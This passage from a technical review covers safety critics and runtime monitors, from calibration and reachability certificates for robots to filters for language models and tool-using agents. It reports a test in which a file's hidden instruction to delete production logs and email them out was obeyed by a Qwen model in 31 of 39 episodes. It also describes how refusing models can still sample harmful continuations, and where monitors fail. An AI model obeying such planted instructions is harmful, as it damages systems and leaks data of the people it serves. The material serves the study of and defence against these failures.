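The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of states in each bin:

ECE = 0.7 · 0.01 + 0.2 · 0.15 + 0.06 · 0.30 + 0.04 · 0.30 = 0.067

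This critic ranks states well. If we pick at random one state that led to failure and one that didn't, the first has the higher score 88% of the time, counting ties as half. This measure is called the AUROC, and guessing would give 50%. But all the critic's probability estimates are too low. A filter that should block any state with a failure probability above 0.1 lets the second bin through, even though 20% of the states in that bin lead to failure. The false-safe rate is 45%.

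If the engineer replaces each score with the observed share in its bin, the same threshold also blocks the second bin. The false-safe rate falls to 12%, while the false-alarm rate rises from 4% to 22%. The ranking hasn't changed, so lowering the threshold to 0.03 would have had the same effect, but finding the right threshold takes the same outcome data. The problem affects any critic whose score isn't a true probability, including discounted critics, critics trained on extra failures, and EigenSafe, whose scores are only relative.

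A low ECE doesn't make a critic useful. A critic that estimated 12% for all 1,000 states would have an ECE of zero, because 12% of them lead to failure, but a filter couldn't use its estimates to tell which states are more dangerous. If only one state in 10,000 led to failure, a critic that always estimated zero would have an ECE of 0.0001. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (0 or 1), and it is also lower when a critic gives higher probabilities to the states that lead to failure. It is 0.078 for the critic in the table, 0.064 after the correction, and 0.106 for the critic that always estimates 12%.

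### Predicting safety from camera images

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) measured calibration for predictors whose only inputs are recent camera images and the controller's actions. Safety meant staying on the track for a simulated racing car, keeping the pole within 6 degrees of upright for a simulated cart pole, and staying in the right-hand lane for a donkey car, a small physical robot car.

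One study compared eight predictors. Four "monolithic" predictors went directly from images to a probability of safety, while four "composite" ones used a world model to forecast what would happen and then classified the forecast. The horizons were 60 to 180 steps for the racing car, 10 to 30 for the cart pole and 30 to 90 for the donkey car. The label records only whether the system is safe at the end of the horizon, so a car that leaves the track and returns in time counts as safe.

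Accuracy fell quickly as the horizon grew. For the racing car, false-safe rates ranged from 17% to 29% at 60 steps and from 34% to 54% at 180. At 180 steps, the composite predictors had lower false-safe rates than the monolithic ones. But three of the four may just have predicted failure more often, because their F1 scores, which count both kinds of error, were worse than those of every monolithic predictor.

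Mao and colleagues balanced the training data so that half the labels were unsafe, which by itself distorts the stated probabilities. They then corrected the probabilities using separate data, choosing among seven recalibration methods. Three of these are:

- Temperature scaling divides log(p/(1 − p)) by a constant T. A T above 1 moves every probability towards 0.5.
- Histogram binning replaces each score with the observed share in its bin, as in the invented example.
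- Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, so it can't reverse the order of two states.

Isotonic regression worked best for the racing car, and a relaxed version of it, which averages several nearly non-decreasing functions, worked best for the other two. The table shows the ECE before and after recalibration at the longest horizons, for four of the predictors:

| Predictor | Racing car, 180 steps | Cart pole, 30 steps | Donkey car, 90 steps |
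|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic, convolutional | 0.139 → 0.009 | 0.739 → 0.006 | 0.280 → 0.075 |
| Monolithic, recurrent (LSTM) | 0.168 → 0.012 | 0.212 → 0.018 | 0.334 → 0.208 |
| Composite, recurrent (LSTM) | 0.004 → 0.001 | 0.526 → 0.012 | 0.243 → 0.032 |
| Composite, transformer with discrete codes | 0.052 → below 0.001 | 0.259 → 0.011 | 0.221 → 0.146 |

Across all predictors and horizons, recalibration lowered the ECE in 71 of 72 comparisons. The errors that remained were largest on the physical car.

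Some of the published figures can't be right, however, because the ECE can never exceed the square root of the Brier score. For the convolutional predictor on the cart pole, the reported Brier score before recalibration is 0.19, so the ECE can be at most 0.44, but the reported ECE is 0.739. A predictor with a low ECE can also still predict poorly. On the racing car, the composite LSTM had an ECE of 0.001 after recalibration, but its Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time.

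Mao and colleagues also use conformal prediction to put error bounds on the stated probabilities. They sort the validation data into bins of equal size, draw many random samples from each bin, and measure the gap between the average stated probability and the observed share in each sample. The bound for a bin is the gap that 95% of its samples stay below. The bound averaged 0.09 for the racing car, 0.04 for the cart pole and 0.06 for the donkey car, so a stated 80% for the racing car means roughly 71% to 89%. In the test data, the bounds held 96% to 99% of the time. The bounds apply to the average over a bin, so an individual image can have a very different risk. Drawing more samples from the same recordings also doesn't make the recordings more representative.

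### Lowering confidence when inputs look unfamiliar

Recalibration works for conditions like those in which the engineers collected the data. Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, adjust the correction while the car is driving. Their method computes two anomaly scores between 0 and 1. The image score ρ measures how badly an autoencoder, trained on normal driving, reconstructs the recent images. The dynamics score δ combines 12 signals, such as the world model's uncertainty and unusual steering patterns. Both scores raise the temperature:

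T = T_k · exp( w_ρ ρ + w_δ δ )

T_k is the usual temperature for a horizon of k steps, and the weights w_ρ and w_δ can't be negative. The method first averages the prediction over the original image and eight slightly altered copies, then applies T. If T = 2, a predicted 95% chance of safety becomes 81%. But a 5% chance becomes 19%, so an anomaly also makes predictions of failure less confident. The temperature never moves a prediction across 50%, so it can't change the decisions of a filter whose threshold is 50%.

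The researchers fitted the weights on normal driving and artificial disturbances, then tested the method on a physical donkey car under four other kinds of disturbance. The table gives the ECE, averaged over horizons of 5 to 50 frames:

| Method | Darkness | Blur | Disturbed steering and throttle | Delays | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
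| Fixed temperature | 0.305 | 0.166 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
| Best earlier method | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| New method, image score only | 0.162 | 0.094 | 0.078 | 0.128 | 0.116 |
| New method, both scores | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |

The dynamics score added almost nothing, even when the fault was in the steering. Mao and colleagues explain that a steering fault soon takes the car to places where the images also look unusual. This explanation may not apply to faults that leave the view unchanged.

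Better calibration didn't restore the predictor's ability to distinguish between states. Its AUROC fell from 94% in normal driving to 68% in darkness, and to 55% for predictions 50 frames ahead in darkness, which is close to random guessing. Recalibration can at most make the predicted probabilities reflect that high uncertainty there.

The method assumes that two situations with the same stated probability and the same anomaly scores are about equally safe, whatever caused the anomaly. This is a strong assumption, since a dirty lens and a slippery floor could produce equal scores but very different risks. Mao and colleagues regard the improvement under all four disturbances as indirect support. But the remaining error was twice as large in darkness as with disturbed steering, so the cause may still matter. The scores also reach their maximum of 1 at two standard deviations above the normal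 average, so the method can't distinguish an unusual image from an extreme one.

### Testing the states scored as safe

An engineer can also leave the individual scores alone and test the whole region that a critic scores as safe. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, do this with scenario optimisation, a method that replaces a condition on infinitely many cases with a check on random samples:

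1. Draw N states independently from those that score above a threshold. (In the first round, there is no threshold.)
2. Simulate the learned safety policy from each state.
3. If any run fails, raise the threshold to the highest score among the failing states and return to step 1.
4. Stop when a whole batch has no failures.

If N is at least (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), then with confidence 1 − β, at most a share ε of the remaining region is unsafe. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, N is 75,683. Lowering β from 0.05 to 10⁻¹⁶ raises N only about ninefold. In practice, the procedure stopped within three or four rounds.

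A single failing state with a high score can rule out much of the region. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures. If k of the N runs fail, the guarantee holds for any ε that satisfies

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k

The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer if the true unsafe share were ε. In a nine-dimensional system of three simulated cars avoiding each other, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, which gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the region is safe. Accepting a few failures increased the certified volume from 0.56 to 0.81, while the guaranteed safe share fell only from 99.999% to 99.974%.

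Conformal prediction leads to the same result. It gives the safe share a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution, and Lin and Bansal prove that the two methods are equivalent here.

Retraining the critic on the simulated outcomes can also improve it. In a rocket-landing task with forbidden zones, no region could be certified as 99.99% safe using the original critic. After Lin and Bansal retrained it, giving overestimates of safety 1,000 times the weight of underestimates, the certified region had a volume of 0.19.

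### Where the guarantee stops

These bounds apply to states drawn in the same way as the test states, but a working agent visits states in very different proportions. Suppose 0.01% of the certified region is unsafe, and the unsafe states all lie in a narrow gap between two parked cars. An agent that drives through the gap on every trip will enter unsafe states every time, even though the bound is still correct. Likewise, the bound in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) covers only starting states drawn independently from a stated distribution. All these runs take place in a simulator, so the results also depend on its accuracy.

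Ruling out a missed region of a given size is much harder. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study how many random runs it takes to map the states a system can reach after a time T. In the worst case, any method needs at least

N = (e^(LT) · R/r)ⁿ · ln(1/(2δ)) / 2^(n+1)

runs, where n is the number of dimensions, R the size of the starting region, r the required accuracy, L a limit on how fast neighbouring states can move apart, and δ the permitted chance of error. With 12 dimensions, R/r = 10 and δ = 0.05, this is about 280 million runs if neighbouring states don't move apart at all, and about 46 trillion if LT = 1. Lin and Bansal's N doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, because their bound limits how much of the region is unsafe but leaves open where the unsafe part lies.

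Conformal guarantees are also averages. If ice makes up a tenth of the data, a 95% guarantee could mean 99% on dry roads and 59% on ice. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, explain that no useful method can guarantee the rate for every individual input from a finite amount of data. They compromise by dividing the inputs into groups, based on speed, action and what the camera shows, and calibrating each group separately. The calibration data can come from other places that look similar, but the robot must already have driven on some ice.

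Acting on the critic's score can also break a guarantee, because it changes which states the agent visits. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, trained five reachability critics identically except for their random starting points. They used conformal prediction to estimate how far each critic overestimated safety, and subtracted that from its scores. In 50 simulated overtaking manoeuvres per critic, the filtered car crashed or left the road in 2% of runs with the best critic and 22% with the worst, compared with 46% without a filter.

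The worst critic had the largest correction, so its safety policy took over most readily, often in situations unlike its training data. As a result, more caution didn't reliably make the car safer. Tabbara and colleagues therefore test the critic, threshold and policies together on complete runs from the starting states expected in use. The resulting bound applies to the system as deployed, as long as the starting states are representative.

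*From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) adds a check during operation. When a simulated racing drone is outside the region certified in advance, the method samples states in a ball around the nearest point on the region's boundary, simulates the learned policy from each, and shrinks the ball until no run fails. This concentrates the tests near the drone's current state. Smith and colleagues leave a proof for the whole search to future work, because repeatedly shrinking the ball until a batch passes makes it more likely that one passes by chance.

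### Failures too rare to observe

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure probability that is still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend this rule for n above 30 to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. Setting k = 0 and β = 0.05 in Lin and Bansal's formula gives the same rule.

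| Clean trials | Upper bound on failure probability |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 75,683 | 0.004% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

Showing that a risk is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million with one failure. The same limit applies to a certificate built from the logs of a tool-using agent. Even good results from a small sample leave the true failure rate very uncertain. The best critic in the study by Tabbara and colleagues had one failure in 50 runs, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 9%.

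Checking the calibration of small probabilities is harder still. To confirm a probability of 0.001 with a relative standard error of 20%, an engineer needs about 25 failures, which takes about 25,000 trials that the critic scored at 0.001. The trials must also be independent. Ten thousand video frames from ten drives are closer to ten trials than to ten thousand, because neighbouring frames nearly always have the same outcome.

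Three million trials of 20 seconds each take almost two years of continuous operation on one robot, unless guided testing reduces the number of trials needed. Engineers have to start the count again whenever they change the policy.

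## Language models and tool-using agents

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many models now also act by calling tools such as a file system, a web browser or an email program. To build a safety critic for either activity, an engineer must first define the basic terms.

| Term | Writing text | Calling tools |
|---|---|---|
| State | The prompt and the text so far, or a compressed version of them | The files, accounts and permissions the agent can affect, and the record of the task so far |
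| Action | The next token | A tool call, such as deleting a file |
| Dynamics | The token joins the text | The software, website or person responds |
| Failure set | Text that a judge considers harmful | An outcome, such as a leaked document or an overdrawn account |

When a language model generates text, the dynamics are trivial and known exactly, because each new token is appended to the text so far. All the uncertainty comes from the policy, which is the model's probability for each possible next token. An agent that uses tools sees only part of the state, and nobody has equations for how the unseen part will respond.

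Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that designers should define failure by outcomes instead of wording. For a shopping assistant, the safety margin might be the user's budget minus the total in the cart. They point out that refusing to act, the usual response of filters for language models, isn't always safe, because an agent steering a car towards an obstacle can cause a crash by doing nothing.

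*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes conversations in which a system gradually drifts into an inappropriate role, even though each reply looks acceptable. Checking replies one at a time misses this drift, which is the main reason to predict where a conversation or task is heading.

### Predicting offensive text

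Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply the reachability value to text. Their method, BRT-Align, takes its name from the backward reachable tube. The state z_t is a list of numbers from layer 20 of the language model, computed at the latest token. The model always picks the most probable next token (greedy decoding), so each piece of text has exactly one continuation. A separate classifier, trained on about 58 million tweets, estimates the probability c that the text so far is offensive, and the safety margin is

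ℓ(z_t) = 0.5 − c(text up to token t)

The critic is a small network, which Karnik and Bansal trained in two ways:

- RL-BRT-Align bootstraps from one token to the next, using the discounted equation of Fisac and colleagues with γ = 0.99.
- SAMPLE-BRT-Align trains every state towards the margin of the finished response, ℓ(z_T).

They used prompts from BeaverTails, a data set about harmful content, and completions from five open models: Qwen2-1.5B, Llama2-7b, Ministral-8B, Falcon-7B and gpt-oss-20b. They tested the critics on new BeaverTails prompts and on two other prompt collections. For Llama2-7b, BRT-Align was far better than two earlier methods:

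| Monitor | Unsafe completions caught | Safe completions passed |
|---|---|---|
| SAP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |
| RL-BRT-Align | 98% | 75% |
| SAMPLE-BRT-Align | 96% | 84% |

RL-BRT-Align gave its first correct alarm earlier, at token 7 to 12 on average, depending on the language model, compared with token 10 to 29 for SAMPLE-BRT-Align. Karnik and Bansal report that RL-BRT-Align warned an average of 7 to 10 tokens before the harmful completion.

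They attribute RL-BRT-Align's extra false alarms to the minimum in the equation, which carries the worst margin back to earlier steps. The scoring may also contribute. A completion counted as unsafe only if the finished text was offensive, while RL-BRT-Align learns to estimate the worst margin along the way. If a response starts with an insult and then turns mild enough to pass the classifier, the test counts an alarm as false even though it is correct by the critic's definition.

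The critic can also steer the model. When the score falls below a threshold, the filter tries random changes to the model's hidden state and applies the one the critic scores highest. Among prompts that had led to offensive text, RL-BRT-Align made 54% (Falcon-7B) to 85% (Qwen2-1.5B) of responses inoffensive. Over all prompts, the share of inoffensive responses from Llama2-7b rose from 90% to 96%.

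The steered responses were usually less relevant to the prompt, and one asked the reader to imagine being a snowstorm. Karnik and Bansal describe the changes as minimal, but for Qwen2-1.5B they let the filter move the hidden state by up to 100 units, more than the length of the longest hidden state they measured, which was 80. The search can therefore reach states unlike any that the model produces, where the critic's score is unreliable. They also chose the steering settings using the BeaverTails test set, which may make the results look better than they should.

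Karnik and Bansal used the tweet classifier to label the training data, label the test data and evaluate the steered text. The results therefore show that the critic can predict this classifier's output, but both might fail to flag dangerous instructions that are politely worded. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that offensive language is only one kind of harm.

### Why most alarms can be false

Catching 98% of unsafe completions while passing 75% of safe ones sounds reliable, but most completions are safe, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If a share p of completions is unsafe, and the monitor catches a share r of these but also flags a share f of the safe ones, the share of alarms that are correct (the precision) is

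precision = pr / ( pr + (1 − p)f )

Karnik and Bansal don't name the test set for the 98% and 75% figures, but their discussion suggests it was BeaverTails, where 14.09% of Llama2-7b's completions were unsafe. At that rate, 1,409 of 10,000 completions would be unsafe. RL-BRT-Align would catch 1,388 of them, but it would also flag 2,146 of the 8,591 safe ones, so only 39% of the completions it flagged would be unsafe. The figure would be 50% for SAMPLE-BRT-Align, because it raises fewer false alarms.

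The precision falls further as harm becomes rarer. If RL-BRT-Align's two error rates stayed the same, the results would be:

| Share of completions that are unsafe | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 80% |
| 14% (Llama2-7b on BeaverTails) | 39% |
| 4% (Llama2-7b on UltraSafety) | 14% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |

If 0.1% of completions are unsafe, a monitor has to let through about 99.9% of the safe ones for half of its alarms to be correct. Lower precision can be acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second automatic check, which takes little compute, but a person who has to review 250 harmless responses for each harmful one will soon stop reading carefully.

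### Harm behind a refusal

With greedy decoding, BRT-Align has only one continuation to predict. In ordinary use, models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measure how probable a harmful continuation is, even when the most probable one is a refusal. They need no learned critic, because the model itself supplies the probability of every token:

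1. Start from the prompt and keep only the most probable next tokens, enough to cover 99% of the probability but never more than two.
2. Repeat this for each resulting text until the tree is eight tokens deep. It then has at most 256 endpoints, or leaves.
3. Have another language model judge each leaf, and give it a value of 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it isn't.
4. Work backwards. The value of each earlier text is the sum of the values of its continuations, each multiplied by its probability.

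The last step computes the recursion for failure probability exactly on a small tree. Suppose a model starts a refusal with probability 0.7 and a compliant answer with probability 0.25. The refusal never turns harmful, while the compliant answer turns harmful with probability 0.6 and stays safe with probability 0.3. The probability of reaching a harmful answer is 0.25 · 0.6 = 0.15.

The tree in this example leaves out 5% of the probability at the first step and 10% of the compliant branch at the second, or 7.5% in total. Kapoor and colleagues count the missing part as unknown and add nothing for it, so the true probability lies between 0.15 and 0.225. The gap can be much wider in practice. If two tokens cover 80% of the probability at each of eight steps, the tree contains 17% of the total.

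Kapoor and colleagues tested four open models on 100 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, none of the models produced a harmful response. But the average harmful reachability was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, compared with 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. A test based on one greedy response per request would rate all four as equally safe.

To check the measure, they sampled 100 full responses to each of 540 prompts per model and had a different classifier judge them. Prompts with higher reachability produced harm more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 (1 is a perfect match). The prompts were reworded versions of the requests, so the test doesn't directly confirm the 0.211 for plain requests. Eight tokens are only about six words, so the original judge is probably recognising the start of a compliant answer more often than harmful content itself. A different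 judge could give different figures.

### Warning before an agent causes harm

The token probabilities of an agent's language model can't be used to predict how a website or file system will respond to a tool call, so the agent's safety critic has to learn from simulations or recorded runs.

Pandya and colleagues used simulation to train ReGuard, a small language model that serves as both a reachability critic and a recovery policy. It reads a text description of the situation, but its safety margins come from simulator outcomes. In one test, language models steered a simulated car between obstacles by answering multiple-choice questions. ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a version that knew the exact positions and 40% for GPT-5, which was not trained for the task and was set to minimal reasoning.

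ReGuard was worse at predicting failure than at driving. It recognised 99% of the safe actions, but it also scored as safe 44% of the actions after which its own recovery policy failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates how well it can recover. They also tried a monitor trained only to predict whether the next step would be a failure. This monitor hardly helped, even with a good recovery policy, because its warnings came too late.

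In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and the model ReGuard was built from succeeded from five, but eight carts are too few to rank the three models.

Without a simulator, engineers can estimate the probability of failure by counting what happened in past runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but the risk grows with every minute. ProbGuard describes each moment by yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on, and counts how often one combination of facts follows another. It uses these counts to compute the probability of staying safe and steps in when that probability falls below a threshold.

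In tests on household tasks, asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and preserved 80% of the tasks that the agent completed without a monitor. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than when it was asked to reconsider. In simulated driving, ProbGuard provided up to 16 seconds of warning at a threshold that caused no false alarms.

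In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) use a similar chain for office tasks. An agent that reads a confidential file, summarises it and emails the summary may leak data even though each step looks normal. They rate each step at one of five risk levels, based on the data the agent has seen, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Every agent in their chain eventually reaches the "violated" level, so they use the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps.

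They recorded 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 tasks. On 72 test runs, the monitor caught 94.7% of the violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step in isolation caught 52.6% of the violations and raised false alarms in 38.2% of the safe runs.

The monitor also has information about the type of task the agent is doing, which may explain the whole result. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and 80 of 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the 157 runs on system administration and debugging. A rule that raised an alarm on every communication and data-handling task, regardless of the agent's actions, would catch 180 of the 186 violations (97%) and raise false alarms in 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%), which is nearly the same as the monitor's performance. The monitor would also be less useful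 on tasks where violations are rare. If its error rates were the same for debugging, where 3% of runs had a violation, only about 20% of its alarms would be correct.

The labels are also uncertain, because the rules that assign the risk levels depend on which tool the agent used but not on what it wrote. An email with all personal details removed can still count as a leak.

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, replace the hand-written levels with a world model that keeps a compressed summary of the run and predicts how the next tool call will change it. One output estimates whether the call is itself hazardous, and another whether the run is heading towards a hazard. For a step that comes n steps before the first hazard, the second output's training label is

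exp( −(n − 1)/ρ )

up to a maximum distance, with ρ setting how fast the label shrinks. This has the same form as the discounted failure score, with exp(−1/ρ) as the discount factor, so it isn't a probability either.

DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs, taking 25 milliseconds per call. A monitor that stopped every run at the first step would score 100% on that measure, so the live test is more informative. In that test, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 73% and preserved 90% of the agent's usefulness, the best balance of safety and usefulness among the filters compared. Lin and colleagues set the thresholds using safe runs, which limits false alarms but not missed hazards.

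### Do predictions lead to safer actions?

A general language model can also serve as the world model. *SafePred* (2026), a filter for agents that operate computers, uses one to describe the short- and long-term risks of each proposed action, then blocks risky actions or has the agent plan again. For example, deleting log files does no visible harm now but makes a later audit impossible.

In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with four recent models. In one version, the agent could ask for a prediction. In the other, a filter checked each eligible action and blocked those with a predicted risk. The table compares agents without predictions and agents behind the blocking filter. The safety score (out of 100) measures how well the agent respected limits on tools, files and information. "Safe success" is the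 share of simulated household tasks that the agent completed with confirmed safety.

| Model | Office tasks: safety score | Office tasks: completion score | Household tasks: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

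The blocking filter improved the safety scores of all four models on office tasks, but only one model clearly benefited on household tasks. The filter also increased token use per office task from about 135,000 to 850,000.

Predictions helped much less when agents could choose whether to request them. The agents requested a prediction in 25% to 47% of office runs and almost always changed their action afterwards, but they replaced an unsafe action with a safe one in at most 20% of cases.

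Zhao and colleagues also tested how well seven models could predict risk up to six actions ahead in recorded runs. Several missed many more of the risky actions when predicting more than one action ahead, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. This is another effect of base rates, because when most actions are safe, a predictor that rarely predicts risk is right most of the time.

To test whether the content of the predictions mattered, they replaced the explanations with unrelated text for the Qwen model. The safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6, which they take as evidence that the agent doesn't faithfully use what it reads. But the filter still had the original verdicts on what to block, so the test shows only that the explanations weren't needed for safety. The explanations did help the agent complete tasks, since the completion score fell by 10 points without them.

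When Zhao and colleagues reversed the verdicts as well, the safety score rose to 90.1 and the completion score fell to 13.7. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule, so a safety score means little without the completion score. They also tried replacing the predictions with the result of trying each action in a copy of the environment. The safety score was 84.7, no better than with predictions, so errors in predicting the next step were probably not the main problem.

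### A bound for any model behind the filter

The counts in ProbGuard and SafetyDrift describe the habits of one agent, and they can become wrong when its owner switches to a new language model. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, avoid this by asking how much harm the worst possible model could do with the actions that a filter allows. Most critics in earlier sections assume either the current policy or the safest one, while this method assumes the most dangerous one. It has six steps:

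1. Describe the state by a few yes-or-no facts, such as "has permission to write" or "an irreversible call has happened".
2. Sort the tool calls into types, and list the states that each type could lead to from each state. One action, HALT, hands control to a person and counts as safe.
3. For each pair of state and action, fix a number n before looking at the logs, and record the outcomes of the first n uses.
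4. Form a confidence set of all outcome probabilities that are close enough to the recorded frequencies.
5. Work backwards from the last step, always assuming the worst permitted action and the worst probabilities in the set.
6. If the resulting risk is above the chosen limit, forbid another action and repeat.

With k steps left, the calculation in step 5 is

V_k(s) = max over permitted a of ( max over P in the set of E( V_{k−1}(s′) ) )

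The value is 1 in the failure set and 0 after HALT. At the chosen confidence level, V_T at the start is an upper bound on the probability of harm within T tool calls for every model behind the filter, including a model that tries to cause harm.

Fixing n in advance is necessary because agents react to outcomes. If an agent stops using a tool after a bad result, the number of uses in the log depends on the outcomes, and ordinary confidence bounds don't apply. If the log has fewer than n uses, the method allows any probabilities over the listed outcomes. It therefore treats an untried action that could cause harm as certain to cause it.

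The size of the confidence set follows from

β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2^m − 2)R / δ ) )

where m is the number of possible outcomes, R the number of state-action pairs and 1 − δ the confidence. β limits the total difference between the true probabilities and the recorded frequencies, added up over all outcomes. Suppose a tool call has two possible outcomes, a normal result and permanent damage, and the log contains 2,000 uses without any damage. With 50 pairs and 95% confidence,

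β = √( (2/2,000) · ln(2 · 50/0.05) ) ≈ 0.087

Shifting probability from the normal result to damage changes both probabilities, so at most β/2, or about 4.4%, can be shifted. The certificate must include this risk for each use, even though the log contains no damage. If a task allows ten uses, the bound rises to 36%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take about 145,000 logged uses.

Much of this caution comes from the formula, which treats an outcome that never occurred the same way as any other. The 3/n rule, adjusted to cover 50 pairs at once, would give a risk of about 0.35% per use.

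### Testing the certificate

Baheri and Wei first checked the bound on a small grid with an unsafe block in the middle, where they could calculate the true risk. With 12,000 logged runs and a risk limit of 10%, the filter's certified risk was 7.2%, while the true risk with the worst possible controller was 0.9%. They repeated the procedure with 100 new sets of logs at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the bound. However, the first filter forbade half of all state-action pairs.

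The second test was a simulated file system where an agent had to get confirmation before changing production files. The logs came from a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. One filter treated the recorded frequencies as exact. It certified zero risk and forbade nothing, and a hostile controller caused harm every time. Baheri and Wei's filter also certified zero risk, but it forbade 4% of the state-action pairs, and the hostile controller could not cause harm.

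The zero must come from the lists of possible outcomes, not the counts, because with 4,000 uses per pair, a permitted action that could lead directly to harm would have added about 3% to the bound. The filter is safe in this test because it blocks the few calls that, according to the lists, lead towards harm.

Baheri and Wei then tested the same filter on seven controllers, which were the scripted agent and three sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model, with each size run at two levels of randomness. In 39 of each controller's 150 episodes, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, between 0% and 85% of a controller's episodes ended in harm. With it, none of the 1,050 episodes had an unsafe outcome. This is compatible with a harm rate of up to 2% for any one controller, or up to 0.29% on average across all seven.

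The largest model had followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 episodes. The filter blocked all 39 attempts to delete the logs, and the model still completed 55% of its tasks, the same share as before. At the lower level of randomness, the middle model's completion rate rose from 3% to 39%, because a blocked call made it go back and get the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model never completed a task at that setting.

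These episodes confirm that the filter works with real language models, but they provide little evidence about the assumptions behind the bound, because Baheri and Wei built the file system and knew which facts mattered.

The facts must contain everything from the past that affects what happens next. Baheri and Wei test this by checking whether the outcome of a call also depends on the state before the current one. They found no such dependence in the file system, but the test did detect one when they deleted the fact recording confirmation. The test can show that a set of facts is insufficient, but not that it is sufficient. They also prove that if hidden history can change the outcome probabilities by a total of η, the bound grows by at most Tη/2 over T calls. With ten calls, an η of 0.01 can raise the bound by as much as 5 percentage points.

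Engineers must also know every possible outcome of every call. If writing a file can trigger a script that deletes a database, and that outcome isn't on the list, the guarantee fails however long the logs are. It also fails if a type of call is too broad. Emailing a public report and emailing customer records need to be different actions, or the difference has to be included in the facts.

Finally, the environment must respond in the same way whichever model is acting, as a file system usually does. A hidden instruction in a file doesn't violate this assumption, since it only changes what the model proposes, and the bound covers any proposal. But the outcome probabilities do change if a person learns which emails the filter allows and adapts a fraud to them, or if a website treats some agents differently. It must also be safe to stop at any point, which is a reasonable assumption for editing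 files but not for driving a car.
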